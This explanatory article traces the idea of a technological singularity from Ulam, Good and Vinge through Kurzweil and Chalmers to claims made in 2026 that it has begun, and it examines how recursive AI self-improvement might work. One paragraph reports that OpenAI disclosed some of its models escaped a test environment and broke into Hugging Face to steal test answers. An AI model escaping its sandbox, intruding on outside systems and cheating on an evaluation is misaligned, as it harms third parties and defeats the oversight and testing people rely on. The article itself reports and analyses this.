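# The technological singularity: how it is popularly pictured, and whether a self-improving AI would reach it

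## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history, caused by machine intelligence or accelerating technology, after which life could not go on as before. Writers who use the term agree on little beyond that. Some mean that machines will design better machines until human minds fall far behind. Others mean that technology in general keeps speeding up, or that no one can forecast the future past a certain point. The idea is older than its name, and its history explains much of the confusion.

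### From von Neumann to Vinge

After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these made it look as though humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

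The memoir has only one sentence on this. It gives no date and does not mention thinking machines, and since the wording is Ulam's, nobody can be sure that von Neumann used the word "singularity". The sentence just before it describes von Neumann's worry, which later writers rarely mention, that people might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In context, the remark concerns what people will care about at least as much as how fast their machines will be.

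*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It also notes that the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. Good's widely cited version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is the founding text of the subject. It opens on a hopeful note, claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

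Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that surpassed everyone only at mathematics would not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit. Good expected all this to transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good also thought it more probable than not that it would happen within the twentieth century, which was wrong.

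The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print. Ten years later he spread the idea with an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

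Artificial intelligence was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge spent much of the essay on the human-machine routes, which he thought were probably easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

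Vinge expected a rupture by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and Vinge called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded". He also said the prediction could fail if people never managed to automate the design work behind better hardware. Hardware performance would then level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought fast progress without one would produce only a glut of technical riches.

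### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Applied to history, the term implies that some quantity, such as the speed of computers, would become infinite at a definite date. Exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage each year, never becomes infinite in a finite time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a process that would, in which each generation of machines finishes its work in half the time of the last, so that infinitely many generations fit into a few years. He adds that the laws of physics would stop it short of infinity. According to Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, few people if any find the infinite version plausible, but the name has led some critics to dismiss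 the whole subject as unphysical.

Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", refers to a different mathematical object. Near an *essential* singularity, a function does not approach infinity or any other value. The function e^(1/z), for instance, comes arbitrarily close to every complex number within any distance of z = 0, however small. It is unknown whether Ulam chose the adjective with this in mind. If he did, he was describing a rule that stops being useful for prediction, which is closer to Vinge's idea than to a curve that rises to infinity.

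The other image is the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary from behind which no light escapes. It limits what a particular observer can see. Nothing becomes infinite there, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Much of Vinge's essay fits this image better than the mathematical one. He wrote, for example, that science-fiction writers trying to extrapolate honestly had come up against "an opaque wall across the future". In *Singularity*, a message to an online discussion, Vinge (1998) agreed that "horizon" would be the more accurate word for what a person who became greater than human would see. He kept the stronger word, "singularity", because he expected a change as large as the gap between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" sounded to him like past technological changes, which flexible human minds could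 get used to.

So the two images need different evidence. Proof that growth must slow down would refute the claim about infinity but not the claim about the horizon, because a mind could stop growing and still be impossible for us to predict. Conversely, a quantity that rose to infinity along a known formula would be predictable until the date it became infinite.

When pressed in a 1998 discussion on how unknowable the future would be after a singularity, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He held that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The economist Robin Hanson, who ran the discussion, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity*). This claim is much weaker than the one usually attributed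 to Vinge, and more defensible.

### Three versions, and a longer list

The standard classification of these ideas comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was a leading advocate of one of them. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past underestimates the change to come. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
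- **The prediction horizon**, Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

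The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong horizon claim because it assumes that the future stays predictable. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim because it assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work. Yudkowsky complained of writers who mash the schools into "Singularity paste", but the habit is hard to avoid. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, states that later authors renamed Good's explosion "the Singularity", and it cites Kurzweil and Vinge, whom Yudkowsky assigns to the other schools.

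Usage spreads a good deal further than three schools. Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature.

| Meaning | What "the singularity" then refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeding up the development of more technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improving themselves in a strong feedback loop |
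| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of a smarter-than-human mind |
| Prediction horizon | A point past which present knowledge cannot forecast |
| Phase transition | A shift to new forms of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection that raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | The moment when growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow |
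| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that reaches infinity in finite time |

Some of these meanings are similar, and others are nearly opposite. Under the inflexion-point definition, for example, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends. Even writers who use the same meaning can disagree about whether the singularity would happen in one project or across the whole economy, and whether it would take days or centuries. Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay alone uses several of the meanings. Yudkowsky eventually gave up on the word, writing that it had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that readers would do better to forget it and look at the underlying issue.

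One of the three main versions of the singularity could come true without the other two. Suppose that by 2070, computing, medicine and energy have improved by a steady percentage every year for decades, so each decade has brought more change than the last, and forecasters who extended the curves in 2030 got their dates right. AI programs are everywhere, but none surpasses the best people in every field, and people still direct the research. In this future, accelerating change is true, including its strong claim that the curves can be used to predict when technologies will arrive, but there has been no intelligence explosion and no event horizon has been reached.

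In a different hypothetical history, technology stagnates after 2030, until in 2069 one laboratory produces a single mind far beyond any human. It cannot build a better one, because the next step is too hard even for it, and no one can predict what it will do. This history has a prediction horizon, but no steady acceleration and no intelligence explosion. In another version, after the same stagnation, the new mind designs a better successor, which designs another, and so on through a dozen generations in a year. All of them pursue one fixed and published aim, to cure a list of diseases. Nobody can follow their reasoning, but everybody can foresee the outcome, much as a spectator who could never guess Deep Blue's next move could safely bet on it against a beginner. This is an intelligence explosion without a prediction horizon for the outcome that matters, and it happens forty years after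 the forecasters' smooth curves failed.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Chalmers proposes that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison assumes that intelligence can be measured across very different systems, which Chalmers grants is open to doubt. He also does not count speed alone as intelligence. Vinge similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which requires more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

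Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The term covers a company whose current models do part of the work on their successors, as well as a lone program rewriting its own code. The generation time is how long one round takes, and it depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop through software, which has the shortest delays, from loops through chip technology and through chip production, where each round may have to wait for new factories. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence that such loops might produce. It need not go to infinity, and it is not guaranteed, since every round could yield less than the one before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against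 the hypothesis that self-improving agents would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a singularity, and in which of these senses, depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and on what runs short along the way.

A separate question is what kind of mind would result. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. That is a change of mode, meaning a change in what a mind is made of, how it is organised or what it pursues, and it is not obviously the same as being able to do more. In an interview with Kevin Kelly, Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), Vinge said that a person who grew a million or a billion times bigger would resemble the original about as much as an adult resembles a zygote, and that this began to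 sound like death. Kelly answered that it sounded like birth. Both assumed that enough growth turns a mind into something else, though a dog's mind could run a million times faster and remain a dog's, and a human mind copied exactly into a computer would change its material without becoming more intelligent.

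## How popular accounts picture the singularity

In films, magazine articles and everyday talk, the singularity is usually told as a short story. A machine becomes as intelligent as a person, then rewrites its own program to become more intelligent still. Within days or hours it is far more intelligent than humans and has something like the powers of a god, and it saves people, merges with them or wipes them out. The parts of this story come from different people over about fifty years, most of whom claimed something narrower.

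### Where the parts of the story come from

The first step goes back to Turing and Good, though the threshold has dropped since. Good's argument starts from a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Popular versions usually ask only that AI overtake "human intelligence", the phrase in Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, as if intelligence were measured on a single scale. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes University of Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If Riemer and Peter are right, AI passes human level at different times for different tasks, and the time that matters most for Good's loop is when it passes human level at designing AI.

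Good's machine designs other machines. The picture of a single program editing its own code became common later, through Yudkowsky among others, and it suggests a much faster process. A program that could improve itself by changing a few lines might do so again a minute later. Companies that build today's leading AI systems have to train each new model on large amounts of data, and a training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

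The "days or hours" are harder to trace. Good's description of the explosion gave no duration. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the defence computer Skynet goes online on 4 August, becomes self-aware on 29 August and starts a nuclear war. In 1993 Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". The closest match in academic writing is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Bostrom also described moderate takeoffs of months or years and slow ones of decades or centuries, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into "months or less". Their group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the evidence shows that such an explosion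 is possible, but do not say it is certain.

To convey the speed, Fair Observer retells the fable of the chessboard, with one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. It puts the total above 18 trillion, but the total is about 18 quintillion, a million times more. The fable shows how quickly steady doubling produces huge numbers, but each doubling takes as long as the one before. For an AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a few hours, the rounds of improvement would have to become extremely short, and the fable gives no reason to expect that.

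The godlike powers in the popular story come mostly from Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that evolution moves towards more intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, qualities that people ascribe without limit to God, and that the last stage of history would be a universe that "wakes up". He was describing a whole civilisation of merged humans and machines spreading through space. The popular story gives these powers to one computer soon after it is switched on, although thinking quickly does not by itself build anything. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems better than humans at everything might not speed up technology very much, since experiments and supply chains for special materials take time.

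Popular accounts differ on how the singularity would end for humans. Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, though he worried about whether it would be docile. Kurzweil predicted that humans would merge with machines. Vinge named "the physical extinction of the human race" as a possibility, and *Is This the Singularity?*, a recent newsletter essay, repeats the phrase. Most people probably met the idea through films. *The Singularity Has Arrived*, an article in the Australian church magazine *Insights*, names *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *Transcendence* as films built on the premise. In the first two, humans fight machines for control of the Earth.

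### Kurzweil's law, charts and dates

Kurzweil did more than anyone else to bring the word "singularity" to a general audience. His central idea, the law of accelerating returns, is that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because each stage builds on the products of the one before. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. Success also attracts money, which pays for more research. Any particular technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. As it levels off, the pressure to replace it grows. Computing moved this way from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil argued that the separate S-curves join into one long exponential.

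He makes much of his argument with charts. They use a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line. The best known chart shows how much computation a fixed sum of money bought over the twentieth century, across all five technologies. Its line bends slightly upwards, which means the growth rate itself rose. Other charts cover computer memory, DNA sequencing and the number of machines connected to the internet.

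Most of these charts show prices and quantities, but Kurzweil drew conclusions about knowledge from them. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting biological data with understanding biology. Sequencing a genome gets exponentially cheaper, while knowledge of what the genes do grows slowly. Other critics questioned the extrapolation. Someone who had projected the progress of space travel forward from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases long ago.

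Kurzweil based his dates on the growth of computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by around 2020. He predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He set the singularity at 2045 because he expected that by then the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, enough to transform human life. No quantity in the calculation becomes infinite. The calculation also does not depend on runaway self-improvement by machines, although Kurzweil expected that too.

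Kurzweil knew that a thinking machine would need software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, which tiny robots would scan from the inside during the 2020s. That has not happened, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 came instead from training neural networks on huge quantities of text and other data. His date of 2029 for human-level machines looks much less rash than it did in 2005, but part of his reasoning was wrong.

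Kurzweil expected the merger to be gradual. People would add implants to their brains, and the non-biological part of their thinking would grow until it far outweighed the rest. In his view, the intelligence of the future would therefore still be human civilisation. Popular accounts often cite him for the opposite picture. Fair Observer, for instance, describes human intelligence as stuck in a "biological prison" while AI moves on. The same article credits Kurzweil with placing a "moment of transcendence" fifteen years after the singularity. Kurzweil himself predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, about the same gap, so the article appears to have called the earlier event the singularity.

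*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil's sequel, keeps both dates, the law and the merger, but relies less on brain scanning and more on the success of neural networks. It also defines the singularity more plainly by the merger, in which artificial neurons in the cloud will extend the human brain and multiply its computing power millions of times. Kurzweil now advises a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, and still sees this kind of growth as humanity's purpose. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In the same feature, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil had argued in 2005 that a person is an evolving pattern and not a particular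 set of molecules. His argument addresses replacing the material, but Schneider is also worried about how far the pattern can change and still be the same person.

### The comparison with religion

Promises of a coming date, a new body and an end to death reminded many readers of religion. Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will lift living believers up to heaven before the end of the world. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod mocked the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", and the phrase became common, usually as "the rapture of the nerds". The columnist Alex Beam made the same comparison in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The philosopher John Gray thought the singularity echoed myths in which a world-changing event interrupts history.

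The fullest study is *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci compared books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both sets of writings divide the world sharply into good and bad, and express a sense that life is not as it should be. Both promise that a new world will arrive soon and that its inhabitants will have better bodies. In the AI version, ageing flesh and slow brains take the place of sin, and computers supply the new bodies. Geraci drew the comparison to describe a cultural influence, not to refute the AI predictions. He also argued that such promises help win attention and money for research.

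The comparison fits Kurzweil very well, since he called leaving biology behind a spiritual undertaking, but it fits Good's argument much less well, because that argument doesn't involve resurrection.

The usual reply is that an idea can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Cold War descriptions of nuclear war often sounded like the Book of Revelation, but the missiles were real. Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on facts about AI research, not on the history of apocalyptic writing. The comparison can help explain why some people believe in the singularity more firmly than the evidence warrants, and show where wishes may have shaped a forecast. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he has strong reasons to hope that medicine will soon be able to keep people alive indefinitely. His forecast that it will therefore deserves closer checking, though he may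 still be right.

### From a break in history to the present day

For decades, people placed the singularity in the future. That began to change in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a short essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but the rest is much calmer. Altman expected wonders to become routine, and people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that it was not the same as an AI updating its own code entirely on its own.

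Altman used the older idea's terms to mean nearly the opposite. An event horizon is supposed to hide what lies behind it, but he forecast the next several years, with AI producing new insights in 2026 and robots doing physical tasks in 2027. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", on an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point, so no point marks a break. By this definition, someone in 1925 could equally have said that the singularity was under way. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that all will be well, when by default it probably will not be.

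Press coverage was less cautious. Fortune (2025) reported Altman as saying that humanity had passed the event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself". Altman did not put it that way in the essay, and his sentence about larval self-improvement is a weaker claim.

In 2026, several technology leaders announced that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) collect many of these statements. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) cover two of them in more detail.

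| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and xAI | "we have entered the singularity" | Kahn |
| 19 May | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Semafor |
| 22 July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Shivam |
| 25 July | Sam Altman | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | ABC News |
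| August | Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | The world "had entered the singularity" on 1 January | Kahn |
| October | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | The singularity began this year | Kahn |

The speakers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Hassabis said that he uses it to mean "the era that we're in". For Clark, it is the moment when AI speeds up science so much that humans struggle to keep pace. The Collisons, who admitted that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", had seen a jump in new businesses. Stripe's service for setting up companies handled more than twice as many incorporations as before, Kahn reports, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year. These striking figures would look the same if AI had simply become a very useful office tool. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March that human-level AI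 had in effect already arrived, and later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

Clark's use of "singularity" best shows how far the word's meaning has shifted. In their September paper, Chan, Clark and their colleagues wrote that productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they were probably getting close. A month later, Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. The two statements are consistent only if the singularity no longer requires an intelligence explosion. Clark cited Vinge for his definition, but Vinge thought that fast progress without a superhuman mind would not be a singularity.

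Several researchers objected on these grounds. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked whether the singularity had arrived, answered "No, and nor does Altman". His reason was that Altman himself expected the necessary abilities only years later. "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. Bostrom, who was less dismissive, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but thought they were held back by their inability to keep learning on the job. He also compared the singularity to the horizon of a black hole, which people could cross without noticing. If so, life still feeling normal is weak evidence either way.

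Much of the July coverage mixed the singularity with a security incident. A few days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, took this as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". TechCentral's article notes that the models were pursuing a goal humans had set and had not built a successor. It adds that nobody stopped the intrusion for about a week. The incident is therefore good evidence that people can lose control of today's systems, but very little evidence of a self-improvement loop.

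In practice, recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, though Shivam suggests that, unlike the singularity, it can be checked because a system is either doing it or not. AI may write most of a company's code while people still choose the research problems, so one reporter can say the company has achieved recursive self-improvement while another says it is nowhere near.

Words change, so the new usage is not wrong, but it can mislead. A reader who accepts that the singularity has begun, in the sense that progress is very fast, may then assume that the rest of the old story must follow.

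### What researchers and the public believe

The largest survey of experts is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded, about 15% of those contacted. One question, which 299 of them answered, presented an argument similar to Good's, describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those 299, 29% gave the argument a more than 60% chance of being broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% gave it a chance of 40% or lower.

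Other respondents were asked to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For the chance that there would be machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. These researchers mostly expected very large changes eventually but doubted that they would come quickly, which is nearly the opposite of the popular story.

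The survey's results call for caution, partly because it is three years old and AI has advanced a great deal since. Its answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the concern that the survey leaned towards alarm. In the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues reply that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

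Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked for reasons in a smaller and more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet sixteen of the interviews contained doubts about explosive growth, mostly on technical grounds such as limits on computing power or data. Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

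Each group had an explanation for the other's view. One academic said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and gain from exaggeration. Both pressures are probably real, so it is hard to treat either group as neutral.

The interviews cannot show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through recommendations, so people already interested in the subject were more likely to take part. The definition they read out is also loose, so some interviewees may have been judging a stronger claim than others. In it, each generation of AI develops the next "faster and better than the last time", and the result is exponential growth, but if every round brings the same percentage gain in less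 time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential.

Pollsters ask the public simpler questions. In a late May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll of Americans, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI is better or worse than humans at reasoning and thinking. Among adults under 45, 21% said better, 27% about the same and 38% worse. Among older adults, 14% said better, 17% about the same and 47% worse. Another YouGov report from 2026 found that the share of Americans who rate computers as more intelligent than people had doubled since 2022. A slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Android Central reported that most of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey thought AI would surpass ordinary people. None of these questions mentions a machine that improves itself, so the answers measure belief in only the first step of the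 popular story.

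## How self-improvement is supposed to work, step by step

The belief that machines will outthink people does not by itself lead to an explosion. The rest of the argument comes from Good, who packed it into one long sentence and left some steps to the reader. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
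3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. That machine can design a still better one, and so on.
6. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good skipped steps 4 and 5. Step 5 works if a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, because each machine can then build a better machine than its maker could. But step 5 leaves open how much better each new machine is. If each improvement were much smaller than the one before, the machines could keep improving forever without getting far. Step 6 therefore needs a further premise, about the size of the improvements, and a claim about speed would need another about how long each improvement takes.

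### Chalmers's version

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is superintelligence. He has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
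3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

These premises imply that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than the hours in the popular story. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a ban, that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to build others.

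For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He adds that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually copy in software. The second premise depends on how people first build AI, because some methods of producing human-level intelligence cannot easily be extended to produce more. Human reproduction is one such method, since parents cannot adjust the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain is another, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. With machine learning, a better learning algorithm or a longer learning process tends to give a better system. Today's AI companies use machine learning, which supports Chalmers's second premise.

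The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could build. The thesis says that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose that people build a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves. By the thesis, that machine can build one at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the nth generation can reach at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Suppose instead that the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. In that case, no generation is more than about 21% above the human level.

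These figures only make sense on a scale where "twice as intelligent" means something. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also shows that the argument works without general intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, increases with it.

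That analysis gives him three kinds of obstacle:

- *Structural obstacles* prevent any ability from amplifying itself for long. Human intelligence may already be close to a ceiling, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles* arise if the ability that explodes brings little else with it. Programs might become vastly better programmers without becoming much better at science or at making peace.
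- *Manifestation obstacles* stop systems from doing what they could do. A disaster or a shortage of energy might intervene, governments might forbid the work, or an AI might not want to build a successor.

Chalmers thought that if a singularity didn't happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of motivation or active prevention. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, and most of the later argument has been about diminishing returns.

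### One round of the loop

A small round of self-improvement took place in March 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent months cutting the training time of Nanochat, a small language model, to just over two hours on one computer with eight specialised chips. He then gave the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* After two days the training time was down to one hour and 48 minutes, and five days later it was one hour and 39 minutes, 18% shorter than Karpathy had managed. He said he "didn't touch anything".

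The agent started from working code and a clear target. It changed the training process and could test each change by retraining the model and timing the run. It found a faster way to train Nanochat, but Nanochat is far too weak to do the agent's job. The agent itself was no better at research than before, so it did not complete a cycle of self-improvement. Its progress also slowed, from roughly 13 minutes saved in the first two days to nine in the next five. This is consistent with diminishing returns, though one short run is poor evidence for any general claim.

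For self-improvement to become a loop, an AI has to improve the model that will do the next round of research. In an AI company, it receives the code and data behind the current model, the results of earlier experiments and a goal, which people still usually set. It may then change the training method or produce new training material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI produces such material in mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The AI writes many problems and keeps only those that pass a check, and the next model trains on them. AI can also help build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which a model learns by trial and error. Researchers try promising changes in small training runs first, because a full run is expensive. A full run produces a new set of weights, the numbers that store what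 a model has learned. If the new model does well on the company's tests, it takes over the research.

The weakest part of this process is the testing. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that try to improve themselves and finds that most soon stop improving. Models that revise their answers using only their own criticism level off after a few attempts, and sometimes get worse. Even programs that rewrite their own code still depend on outside benchmarks, designed by people, to measure whether a change has helped. The training data is also a risk, because models trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models gradually lose variety, which is known as model collapse. The mathematics example partly avoids this because each model's output is checked before the next model trains on it, but no such check exists for whether an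 essay is good or a research plan is wise.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark expected a model to train its successor from end to end within a year or two, though not in 2026. He thought this would probably happen first with a model much less capable than the best ones.

### Fast loops and slow loops

AI could contribute to better AI in several ways, each with its own generation time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives times ranging from decades to seconds. Forethought expects software to be automated first and the building of chip factories last. The table combines Ord's times with Forethought's order.

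| What the AI improves | How that helps the next round | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making technology | Better tools and processes make faster chips | Decades, for a successor to today's most advanced method of printing circuits |
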